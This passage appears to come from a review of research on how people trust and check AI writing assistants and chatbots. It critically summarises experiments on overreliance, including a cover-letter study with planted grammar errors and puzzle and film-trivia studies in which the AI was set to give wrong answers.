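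A model's abilities may not follow the pattern people expect. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two imaginary models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn earlier and find easier. B is the better model, but a user can get worse results from it if she misjudges what it can do. After trying out A, she will probably give it only arithmetic and get 100% correct answers. If she sees B solve a multivariable problem, she may trust it with all three subjects. If she then asks it equal numbers of questions from each, 67% of its answers will be correct.

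Vafa and colleagues compared people's generalisations about what models can do with how real models performed. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm. They matched worse when mistakes did serious harm, because people became overconfident about the largest models after a short interaction. A cautious person uses a model only where she feels nearly certain that it will succeed, but an impressive answer can make her feel that certain about questions the model gets wrong.

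A writer might make this mistake by letting a chatbot compile her reference list because it summarised her notes well. The good summary lowers her estimate of p, the checking rule's term for the chance of an error, though it is little evidence of how accurate the references will be. This example is an extrapolation, because the respondents judged unnamed models on questions with a single correct answer and did not edit any text. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones will fail on different tasks.

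### Confidence and accuracy

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 Americans read answers from three language models, with explanations, and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some were answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, which most participants knew little about, and others were answers to short-answer trivia questions. The models got between 50% and 63% of the selected questions right. Participants tended to overestimate the accuracy of the answers when they read the models' ordinary explanations.

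The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability that the model assigned to its answer. Users do not normally see this number. They measured two gaps between people and models:

- The *calibration gap* concerns whether confidence matches accuracy. Someone is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers she rates at 80% are correct.
- The *discrimination gap* concerns whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

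Discrimination is more useful than calibration for deciding what to check. Suppose two writers estimate how likely each of ten paragraphs is to be correct, and two of the paragraphs contain an error. One writer rates every paragraph at 80%, which is well calibrated but doesn't help her find the errors. The other rates the eight sound paragraphs at 95% and the two flawed ones at 20%. Her average is also 80%, but she knows which two to check. Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better than people could by reading the models' explanations. The models therefore had some information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations did not convey.

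In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident even when the extra words did not improve accuracy. This matters for writing assistants because writers often ask for long text. Length also makes checking harder. Drosos and colleagues watched 15 people analyse data with Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, and found that long or vague replies overloaded them and that verifying results was frustrating. A long answer may therefore lower the writer's estimate of p and raise c, the effort a check takes, and both changes make her less likely to check.

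The size of the overestimate should be treated with caution. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the range of model confidence evenly, although their multiple-choice collection had few questions on which the models were least confident. Participants therefore saw more low-confidence answers than they would have in a random selection, so anyone who expected a chatbot to be right as often as usual would have overestimated its accuracy on this set. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are also now old. Better models may have narrowed the gap between expected and actual overall accuracy, but that would not by itself help people recognise the remaining errors.

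An earlier experiment points the same way, although it asked people about their own judgements rather than the model's answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants judged claims with the help of retrieved passages, generated explanations or both. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was above 0.6 even when their verdict was wrong. Without help, they were mostly guessing, and their confidence was appropriately low.

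### How much the British public trusts chatbots

Enock and Margetts asked people how much they trusted chatbots to give accurate information on six topics. Each person answered for two topics, so the figure for each topic comes from about a third of the sample.

| Topic | Trust at least somewhat | Trust very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 24% |
| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
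| Health | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

Most people have moderate trust in chatbots. Chatbots scored higher for trust than newspapers, television and social media on every topic, and lower than experts and online search. These ratings don't measure how much people check, since someone who trusts a chatbot "somewhat" on legal matters might look up every case it mentions or none of them.

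That people trust chatbots less than search engines suggests they don't simply mistake one for the other, since they would then trust both equally. *Do we trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia*, a focus-group and interview study with 14 people, likewise found that some users trusted ChatGPT less than the other two. One consideration was "perceived gatekeeping", the impression that somebody controls what gets through. The comparison is less clear now that search engines display AI-generated summaries, because a respondent who rates "Google" may be thinking partly of text from a language model.

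Regular use was the strongest predictor of trust. People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the topic, after the researchers accounted for age, gender, education and politics. Good experiences may build trust, as Vafa and colleagues' work would suggest, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more. A survey at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

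The sample also overrepresents chatbot users. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and 93% of their respondents had tried a chatbot. In a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, 58% of people in Britain had. Because regular users are more trusting, the percentages in the table are probably too high for the country as a whole.

### Whether stated beliefs guide behaviour

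People answer interview questions even when they had no theory before being asked. This is a particular risk with drawing tasks, where a participant who has never wondered where her data goes must still draw some boxes and arrows. Drosos and colleagues warn that people who discuss mock-ups or imagined systems may describe a caricature of AI picked up from the media. In their study, participants worked on their own problems with the real Bing Chat, while a researcher typed the prompts. This keeps the conversation tied to what the system can do, but lets the researcher influence how people use it.

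People also combine beliefs that seem incompatible. The interviewees who called ChatGPT a scraping tool also mentioned predictive algorithms, which belong to the statistical picture. When Shi and colleagues asked who was responsible for manipulative replies, participants blamed the company, the model or the user, and often described the responsibility as shared. Classifying each person under a single mental model would therefore lose information. A writer may treat the same assistant as a search engine when she needs a reference and as a colleague when she wants an opinion on her opening paragraph.

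*Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) examines the mismatch between how people describe their relationship with AI and how they act in it. It argues that people struggle to keep stable answers to the questions "What is AI?" and "What is AI to me?", and mostly don't notice the mismatch while they are using the system. If so, a writer could sincerely tell an interviewer that chatbots invent things and an hour later accept a chatbot's assurance that a quotation is real.

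The catalogue of beliefs is therefore better evidence of what people can say about chatbots than of why they skip a check. Chat logs would help because, like Schwartz's requests for cases, they show what a person asked for before anybody demanded an explanation. But logs alone cannot rule out that careless writers adopt convenient beliefs. To find out whether a belief changes checking, researchers have to give different writers different explanations of the same assistant, include errors in its text and record which errors the writers correct.

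## The cover-letter experiment: does knowing how the assistant works improve checking?

Rismani and colleagues gave each of 48 people one of two explanations of the same writing assistant, planted language errors in its suggestions, and compared the cover letters people wrote with it. They expected the fuller explanation to help, but the people who received it wrote letters with more errors. The study gives some reason to doubt that explaining how an assistant works improves checking, but much less reason to think that the explanation does harm.

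### Reasons to expect that understanding helps

The expectation comes from safety researchers, who have long argued that pilots and drivers are better at taking over when automation fails if they understand the system. Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down behind another vehicle. They gave 231 drivers a four-question quiz about such systems. Drivers with three or four correct answers were eligible for the "strong" mental model group, and those with none or one were eligible for the "weak" group. The researchers left out the 91 who scored two.

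Training then widened the gap. The weak group learned how to switch the system on and off and set the speed. The strong group also studied descriptions and diagrams of what the system could and could not do in different situations. In a driving simulator, both groups met hazards that might exceed the system's abilities. Gaspar and colleagues list a work zone and a slow-moving motorcycle among them. When the system failed to detect something ahead, drivers in the strong group generally reacted faster.

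This suggests that knowledge helps, but it doesn't show which knowledge. Because the researchers sorted drivers by what they already knew, the strong group may also have had more experience with the technology. The training also covered the system's limits, and a driver who has learned that the system can miss a motorcycle has a reason to brake early, whether or not she knows how the sensor works.

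An earlier experiment came closer to isolating the effect of knowing how a system works. For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio program that chose songs and let listeners correct it, for example by telling it that a song was too mellow. They randomly assigned 62 people to a 15-minute tutorial on using the program or a 30-minute version that also explained how it worked, such as how it determined that two artists were similar. Everyone then used the program as they liked until the fifth day of the study.

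People who took the longer tutorial scored higher on questions about the program, both right afterwards and on the fifth day, but they were not reliably more satisfied with their playlists. If the tutorial had no effect on satisfaction, a difference at least this large would turn up about 13% of the time (p = 0.129). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

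Kulesza and colleagues found that people whose understanding improved most during the study were more likely to say that adjusting the program had been worth the effort. The relationship was weak, accounting for 7% of the variation in their answers. It may also have arisen because successful adjustments improved people's understanding. The researchers thought this unlikely because, among people who had only the short tutorial, those who made more adjustments did not improve their understanding more. The short-tutorial group's confidence that they understood the program rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, although their understanding scores did not significantly improve.

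A 2013 follow-up by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, offers less support. They gave 17 people printed explanations of a music recommender that varied in accuracy and completeness. The most accurate and complete explanations generally produced the best understanding, but people who understood more were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the songs. Rismani and colleagues nevertheless cite the study for the claim that teaching people how a recommender works makes them more satisfied. The study did not test whether participants could control the recommender better.

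Other researchers have studied knowledge of where an AI fails. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, define a mental model very simply, as a function

m: x → {T, F}

Here x is an input, such as a writing request, and the function gives T if the person trusts the AI to handle it correctly and F if not. The AI's error boundary separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. If a person's m matched this boundary exactly, she would accept every correct output and override every incorrect one without knowing anything about how the AI works. Nobody's m is that accurate, because people learn it from limited experience, but Bansal and colleagues report that even imperfect models can greatly improve the joint performance of a person and an AI.

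### Two videos and one editor

Rismani and colleagues looked for people who had written cover letters and used English every day but knew little about AI writing assistants, so that they would have fewer existing beliefs that might conflict with what a video taught them. Of the 295 people who filled in the screening form, 72 qualified and 48 took part. The researchers randomly assigned 24 to watch a functional video about using the assistant and 24 to watch a structural video that also explained how it works.

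The functional video lasted 3 minutes 58 seconds and showed how to request suggestions and steer them with written instructions. The structural video lasted 8 minutes 54 seconds. It contained the same slides and added that a language model generates the suggestions and software filters them before the writer sees any. It also showed how different opening sentences lead to different suggestions. After the video, participants tried the editor and could ask questions. They then had 15 minutes, or 20 if they asked for more time, to write a cover letter of about 300 words for a customer service job at a fictional company.

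The editor was a modified version of CoAuthor, an open-source platform that Mina Lee, Percy Liang and Qian Yang published in 2022. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model. Of every five suggestions, the software picked two at random and had the model rewrite each with exactly one mistake, such as a verb that did not agree with its subject or a malapropism (a wrong word that sounds like the right one). The researchers chose language errors because they are easy to fix and people rarely disagree about them, but today's assistants seldom make such mistakes on their own.

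The researchers predicted that the structural group would take more control, because people who know how suggestions arise should be better at steering them. They expected this group to request more suggestions, accept a larger share of them, edit them more and write more instructions. They also expected it to accept fewer flawed suggestions and produce better letters with fewer errors. They expected no difference on only one measure of behaviour, the share of the letter that people typed themselves.

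Before the writing task, participants answered seven questions about the editor, which tested whether the videos had taught different things. The structural group got 6.1 right on average and the functional group 5.2. The largest gap was over the filter, which 79% of the structural group and 21% of the functional group knew about. 92% of the structural group and 75% of the functional group correctly answered that a suggestion is a likely continuation of the last sentence, but this difference was not statistically significant.

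That second question matters more for checking, because a likely continuation about the writer's own career may be false. Most of the functional group already knew or guessed the answer. The two groups therefore differed mainly in what they knew about the software around the language model, which makes the experiment a weaker test of structural knowledge than its design suggests.

### What the two groups did

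Most of the predicted differences did not appear. The table shows the averages for each group. Two of the researchers rated letter quality on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Functional group | Structural group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions per 100 words | 7.1 | 7.4 | 0.409 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 65% | 69% | 0.253 |
| Characters deleted soon after accepting, relative to accepted text | 17% | 18% | 0.869 |
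| Instructions per 100 words | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.726 |
| Share of the letter that the writer typed | 61% | 58% | 0.305 |
| Quality: relevance to the job | 3.67 | 3.83 | 0.398 |
| Quality: flow and clarity | 4.04 | 3.96 | 0.869 |
| Quality: tone and style | 4.17 | 4.04 | 0.954 |
| Flawed share of accepted suggestions | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.015 |

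The two groups did differ in language errors. Rismani and colleagues ran each finished letter through Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, and divided the number of suggested corrections by the number of words. The structural group's letters had more suggested corrections per word (t(46) = -2.316, d = 0.67), a moderate difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The functional group averaged 1.6 corrections per 100 words, or about five in a 300-word letter. The structural group averaged about two more per 300-word letter, if correction rates varied by a similar amount in both groups.

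To find out why, the researchers looked at which suggestions people had accepted. The structural group accepted a greater number of flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters (r = 0.352, also a moderate effect). For a 300-word letter, that means about 3.3 flawed suggestions rather than 1.8. A larger share of the suggestions they accepted were flawed, too, but this difference was not statistically significant.

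Both groups still filtered out some of the flawed suggestions. Two in every five suggestions contained a planted error, so if a writer had picked without looking for errors, about 40% of their picks would have been flawed. The structural group's figure was a little over half of that.

People in both groups told interviewers that they had noticed the errors. Some said they had accepted a flawed suggestion and then corrected it, and others said they had avoided flawed suggestions. Nobody described leaving an error in the letter, though the Grammarly counts suggest that some people did. They may have spotted some errors and missed others, or noticed an error and forgotten to return to it.

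### Is overtrust the explanation?

Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as one plausible interpretation. The structural video may have made the assistant seem competent, so that people relied on its suggestions more than they should have. This interpretation is attractive because it would explain how a more accurate mental model could lead to worse checking.

The study did not measure trust. Its final survey covered ease of use, quality, control and ownership. The closest item was whether the suggestions were error-free, on which the structural group averaged 2.13 and the functional group 1.71 on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was not significant, and both groups thought the suggestions contained errors. Participants answered after writing, so the structural group might have started with more trust and lost it, but the survey doesn't show this.

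The researchers also point to ease of use, which the structural group rated higher (4.38 against 3.88). Because they compared the groups on five such ratings, they had set a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 to reduce the risk of a chance finding. The difference in ease of use did not meet that threshold (p = 0.022), but their discussion still describes the assistant as "significantly easier to use" for this group. Even a statistically significant difference would be poor evidence of overtrust, since a longer introduction can make an editor easier to use without making anyone trust its grammar.

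The difference in errors may be partly due to chance. A pilot study with eight people found the opposite result, with errors in 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted, compared with 11% in the structural group. The researchers used this difference to decide how many participants they needed. Eight people are too few to show much, but if the pilot groups were equal in size and the set-up was the same, adding their data to the main study would shrink the gap from 8 percentage points to about 5.

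The main result was also in the opposite direction from the researchers' prediction, although they used a one-sided test, which is designed to detect a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.025, so the result would still have been significant. However, the researchers made at least 16 comparisons between the groups. If the videos had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. That figure is only a rough guide because the comparisons overlap. The Grammarly count deserves more weight than the counts of accepted errors because the researchers planned it in advance, whereas the accepted errors were part of an exploratory analysis with no correction for multiple comparisons.

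A more specific concern is that 66.7% of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 41.7% of the structural group. Non-native speakers may find it harder to spot a malapropism in a suggestion. They may also make more mistakes in the text they type themselves, and Grammarly counts those mistakes too. The effect might be small, since the participants were confident in their English.

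Rismani and colleagues checked whether native language explained the acceptance of flawed suggestions and found no significant effect. But once they included native language in the analysis, the effect of the video was not significant either (p = 0.073 for flawed suggestions per word, compared with 0.015 in the original test). The two tests work differently, so language may not account for the whole change. They did not report a similar check for the Grammarly counts, where the imbalance could matter most.

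If the difference is real, it could have several explanations other than overtrust. The researchers suggest that people in the structural group may have focused on the suggestions' content and paid less attention to grammar. Some people in that group did write more detailed instructions, such as one asking the assistant to "weave" in roles in higher education and mental health. But closer attention to content should have made their letters more relevant, and their relevance scores were not significantly higher.

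Fatigue is another possible explanation, because the structural video was more than twice as long as the functional one. Five of the 24 people who watched it answered incorrectly when asked whether CoAuthor used AI, while everyone in the functional group answered correctly. The researchers think these five misread the question, possibly because of the longer video. But the structural group requested and edited suggestions about as much as the functional group, and five extra minutes of video is not much. A third group watching a nine-minute video that didn't explain the mechanism would have helped show whether fatigue mattered.

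The researchers also raise the possibility that leaving errors was reasonable. Participants were applying for a job that did not exist, so an overlooked mistake had no consequences for them. This could explain why people in both groups let errors through, and it fits the idea that people check less when the stakes are low. But both groups had the same task and the same time, so it would explain the difference between them only if the video changed how much people expected to gain from checking.

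The video's account of the filter could have led participants to underestimate the number of language errors. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but someone who hears that software filters the suggestions may assume that it removes bad ones. The software then added errors to two of the five suggestions on display, which the outline of the structural video doesn't mention. The rest of the explanation also gave participants a reason to expect good grammar, because likely continuations of a well-written letter are usually grammatical. A participant could therefore have underestimated the errors even after reasoning correctly from the video.

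This is a conjecture, since the surveys did not ask what people thought the filter removed. If it is right, the result is less paradoxical, because the cause was an explanation that left out the step that produced the errors. A better explanation might then have improved checking.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to very large. The whole interval is in the direction of more errors, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that the structural video would substantially improve checking, unless the imbalance in native speakers hid a benefit.

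### Explanation and means of control

Rismani and colleagues conclude that accessible controls may do more for writers' sense of control and ownership than a deeper understanding of the system. Both groups felt strongly that the letter was their own, rating their ownership at 3.95 and 3.93 out of 5 on average. Participants said they felt in control because they could choose when to ask for suggestions, reject all of them, or delete what they did not like. Several contrasted this with ChatGPT, which one said "just writes the whole thing". The short suggestions also helped, because people had to do more of the writing themselves.

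These interviews are good evidence of what made people feel in control, but they cannot show that the editor's features matter more than an explanation, because everyone used the same editor. To compare the two, researchers would have to vary both, for example by giving some people an assistant that inserts a whole draft. Participants had also agreed to try an unfamiliar tool under supervision, and might feel differently about one their employer requires them to use.

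A sense of control is also different from oversight, since participants felt in control while some of them let errors through. The freedom to delete a sentence helps only if the writer sees a reason to delete it. The researchers recognise this when they advise designers to put less emphasis on explaining the system and more on features that show the quality of a suggestion or prompt the writer to reflect. CoAuthor had neither kind of feature, so their finding about control supports this advice only indirectly.

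### Teaching how it works and teaching where it fails

The structural video taught people how the assistant produced its text. The drivers with strong mental models had also learned where their system would fail, so the two results do not contradict each other. A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may know that its references are unreliable without knowing why, and someone who has just read about how language models work may never have thought about references.

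The structural video could not have helped much with this kind of error, because the software chose at random which suggestions to spoil. No feature of the writer's request could predict where an error would appear, so no m in Bansal and colleagues' function could have identified the safe requests. Participants could catch the errors only by reading every suggestion. It would have been useful to tell them that about two in five suggestions contained a language mistake, often within the first eight words.

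*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes teaching of this sort. Developers would test how an AI performs on particular groups of cases and tell users the results. A description of a writing assistant might read, "The assistant is usually reliable when it shortens a paragraph you have written, but it is often wrong about publication dates and your own work history." A writer could act on this immediately, whereas she would have to work out equally specific advice for herself from an explanation of the mechanism. The people who watched the structural video had a few minutes to do that before they started writing.

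Descriptions of failures are easy to remember only if the failures follow a simple pattern, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared how different patterns of errors affect people who work with an AI. The descriptions also go out of date. Suppose an assistant makes ten errors in 100 requests, all in references, and a writer catches them all because she looks up every reference. An update then cuts the errors to five, all in summaries. If she still checks only references, she will miss all five, and her text will contain more errors than before the update. Bansal and colleagues therefore argue for updates that remain compatible with what users have learned to expect.

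Knowledge of how the assistant works should stay accurate for longer than knowledge of its current failure rates, because language models have produced text in the same basic way through many versions of these products. But it is less precise, and a writer can't use it to work out whether the current version invents one reference in five or one in 500. A writer may need to know the mechanism to recognise an unfamiliar kind of failure, and the current failure rates to decide how much time to spend checking for familiar ones.

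A follow-up experiment could test both kinds of teaching by assigning each person to one of four videos of equal length, covering the mechanism, the failures, both or neither. It would need more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, it would need about 36 people per group if the true effect is as large as the one in the Grammarly counts, or about 100 per group if the effect is 0.4 standard deviations. Balancing native and non-native speakers across the groups would remove the most obvious alternative explanation.

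The planted errors should also include some that understanding the mechanism helps to predict. In a cover letter, these could be invented facts about the applicant, such as "In my five years as a shift manager, I trained twelve new colleagues." No language mistake draws attention to the sentence, but the applicant can check it in seconds because she knows whether it is true. If understanding the mechanism improves checking at all, it should help applicants catch errors like this.

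## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong answers

Rismani and colleagues planted small language mistakes in otherwise usable suggestions. In other experiments, the AI's whole answer was wrong, and participants could follow it, reject it or sometimes say they didn't know. Most people in these experiments followed most of the wrong answers. The implications for writing depend on how the researchers produced the wrong answers and how often assistants are wrong outside the laboratory.

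### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their preprint reports three experiments using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

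In the first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone. The other 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was shown beside each puzzle. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. These last two figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

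The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues had the same problem with chance agreement in their mazes. A rough correction is possible here if we assume that participants did as well as people working alone whenever they left the chatbot closed. They would then have solved about 19% of the puzzles on which they read a wrong answer, compared with about 46% if they had worked alone. Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy on these puzzles by roughly 27 percentage points, which is still a large effect. If people mainly consulted the chatbot on puzzles they found hard, both percentages would be lower by the same amount and the gap would not change.

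"Surrender" is also a claim about how participants were thinking. A participant may have worked out the tempting answer herself and opened the chat to confirm it, or read the explanation closely and found it convincing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies earlier experiments by whether they measured skepticism, verification or reliance. By that classification, Shaw and Nave have good evidence of reliance but much less evidence that people skipped verification.

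The chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence separately for each answer, and the average was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

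### Incentives, feedback and trust

The third experiment also tested whether payment and feedback would help people judge the AI's advice. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online. They gave about half of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether the answer was right. With both, the share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share of correct advice they followed rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. People became more selective, not just more suspicious, but they still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

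Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that feedback matters. Participants discussed hard questions about science, logic and probability with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. For some people the AI had always been right, and for others always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

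Jones and colleagues chose two-option questions that people had answered correctly only 47% of the time in a preliminary test, slightly worse than chance. Participants therefore had little knowledge to help them recognise bad advice. Writers are often in the same position, and they rarely get quick feedback. If nobody complains about a false date in a published report, the writer has no reason to raise p, her estimate of how often the assistant is wrong.

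Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline made them less accurate, but there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

Reliance on the chatbot also varied with personal traits. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often, and their odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. People who did better on a short reasoning test were more likely to reject wrong advice. Across all the experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat less affected by the chatbot's errors.

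Participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their answers may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot. Shaw and Nave did not ask what people thought a chatbot was. The trust scale would not distinguish someone who trusts it because she thinks it is a search engine from someone who trusts it because it has been right every time she has checked.

### Film questions that the model could not answer

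In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people who have an AI stop admitting ignorance. Following an assistant that is usually right can be a sensible way to save effort, so they looked for questions on which following it would be a mistake. They chose questions about visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Online text rarely mentions such details, so a language model is likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

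Each participant answered six of these questions and could decline any of them. In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined 36% of the time and those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran a replication with 310 people using recorded wrong answers. In the replication, participants declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it.

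Three larger experiments added stakes for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the last two experiments, one in which people had to ask for the AI's answer and one in which it appeared automatically. The "wrong" column is calculated from the other two columns.

| | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
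| **AI on request** | | | |
| No AI, no stakes | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| AI, no stakes | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| No AI, stakes | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% |
| AI, stakes | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% |
| **AI shown automatically** | | | |
| No AI, no stakes | 27.1% | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| AI, no stakes | 7.2% | 1.2% | 91.6% |
| No AI, stakes | 27.1% | 39.3% | 33.6% |
| AI, stakes | 14.3% | 7.1% | 78.6% |

Across the three larger experiments, with no stakes, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when people had AI. The AI therefore replaced answers that people would otherwise have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

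People who saw the AI's answer without asking for it declined about as rarely as those who had to request it, which suggests that the effect does not depend on people choosing to consult the AI. The version with unrequested answers is the closest to a writing assistant that offers text unprompted.

Small stakes helped a little. When the advice was optional, people requested it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose. When it appeared automatically, accuracy increased from 7% to 14%, presumably because people disregarded the advice more often. Still, at 10 cents a question, the average participant in that group would have lost about 39 cents, compared with 4 cents for someone without AI.

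Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But the threshold may have stayed the same while people's confidence rose. In the first of the larger experiments, participants without AI or stakes rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 27.6% of the answers right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and accuracy was 10.0%. When a right answer gains 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering earns money on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with both AI and stakes had an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimates they were usually right to answer, but those estimates were too high.

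Whether that estimate was unreasonable is debatable. The researchers argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong, but participants did not know that. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, the models often answered correctly, although all three failed on the vehicle question. Someone used to such models therefore had some reason to expect a good answer. On the strategy-graded view that Passi and colleagues discuss, which judges reliance by the odds at the time, that person may have acted sensibly.

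The scoring is also flawed because the researchers' answer key accepts one of the three recorded answers about a cartoon turtle, that it is green. A participant who copied every recorded answer would therefore score about 6% on average, so some of the 9.2% who appear to have resisted the AI may have believed it.

### How often assistants are wrong

These experiments measure what people do when the AI's output is wrong. How often an assistant misleads people in ordinary use, and whether access to it helps them overall, also depend on how often it is wrong and how often people consult it.

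Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows how much the error rate matters. If the chatbot is right with probability a, the expected accuracy of people who have access to it is

71.0a + 31.5(1 − a)

per cent. This equals the 45.8% that people managed alone when a is about 0.36. With half of the chatbot's answers wrong, access therefore still raised average accuracy, to about 51%. With 95% of them right, it would raise accuracy to 69%, assuming that people followed the chatbot's advice just as often. In the film experiments, a was close to zero by design, so access could hardly have helped.

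People can also benefit from a model overall and still rely on it too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions about medical cases correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer only 64.6% of the time.

The planted error rates in these studies were 20% in the mazes, 40% in the cover-letter suggestions, about 50% in the puzzles and nearly 100% in the film questions. Real assistants have no single error rate to compare with these, because the rate depends on the model, the request and whether the product searches for sources. The legal research products mentioned earlier produced false material 17% to 33% of the time. Of the 18 answers that the three 2026 models gave to the film questions, 13 clearly match the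 answer key. That sample is tiny, and because the questions are deliberately obscure, it probably exaggerates how often these models fail on routine requests.

A model with a low average error rate can still fail often on some requests. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 of them (62%) wrong, and people who saw its answers adopted the wrong ones more than half the time. Planting errors in 50% of answers is therefore realistic for some requests, but a writer can't easily tell which ones.

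### Why people may miss more of the rare errors

If real assistants are wrong less often than the ones in these experiments, writers will encounter fewer errors, but they may miss a larger share of them. Vigilance research, the study of how well people watch for infrequent events, gives two reasons to expect a higher miss rate.

The first is that people stop checking the text. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey on automation complacency, the tendency to scrutinise an automated aid less as trust in it grows. Under the checking rule, each clean draft lowers p until a check no longer seems worth the effort.

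The second reason applies even to a writer who reads every sentence. She has to decide how suspicious a sentence must seem before she questions it. If errors are rare, most sentences that look odd to her turn out to be fine, and she learns to let them pass. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such decisions, gives a way to estimate the effect. Suppose false sentences seem more suspicious than true ones by two standard deviations on average, and she sets her threshold to minimise the total number of missed errors and false alarms.

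| Sentences that are wrong | Errors she misses | Missed errors per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 7.9 |
| 10% | 54% | 5.4 |
| 2% | 83% | 1.7 |

The numbers are invented, and they depend on how much she minds a missed error compared with a false alarm. If she minds a missed error ten times as much, she misses about 2% of the errors in the first row and 42% in the last. Either way, as the assistant improves, her text contains fewer errors, but she catches a smaller share of them. A high catch rate in an experiment with many planted errors may therefore be a poor guide to what share she would catch with a better assistant.

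Marcoccia and colleagues recognise that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right would reduce people's admissions of ignorance as much. Such a test would need long sessions or many participants, because if 2% of sentences contained an error, a person would have to read about 50 sentences to encounter one.

### From answers to drafts

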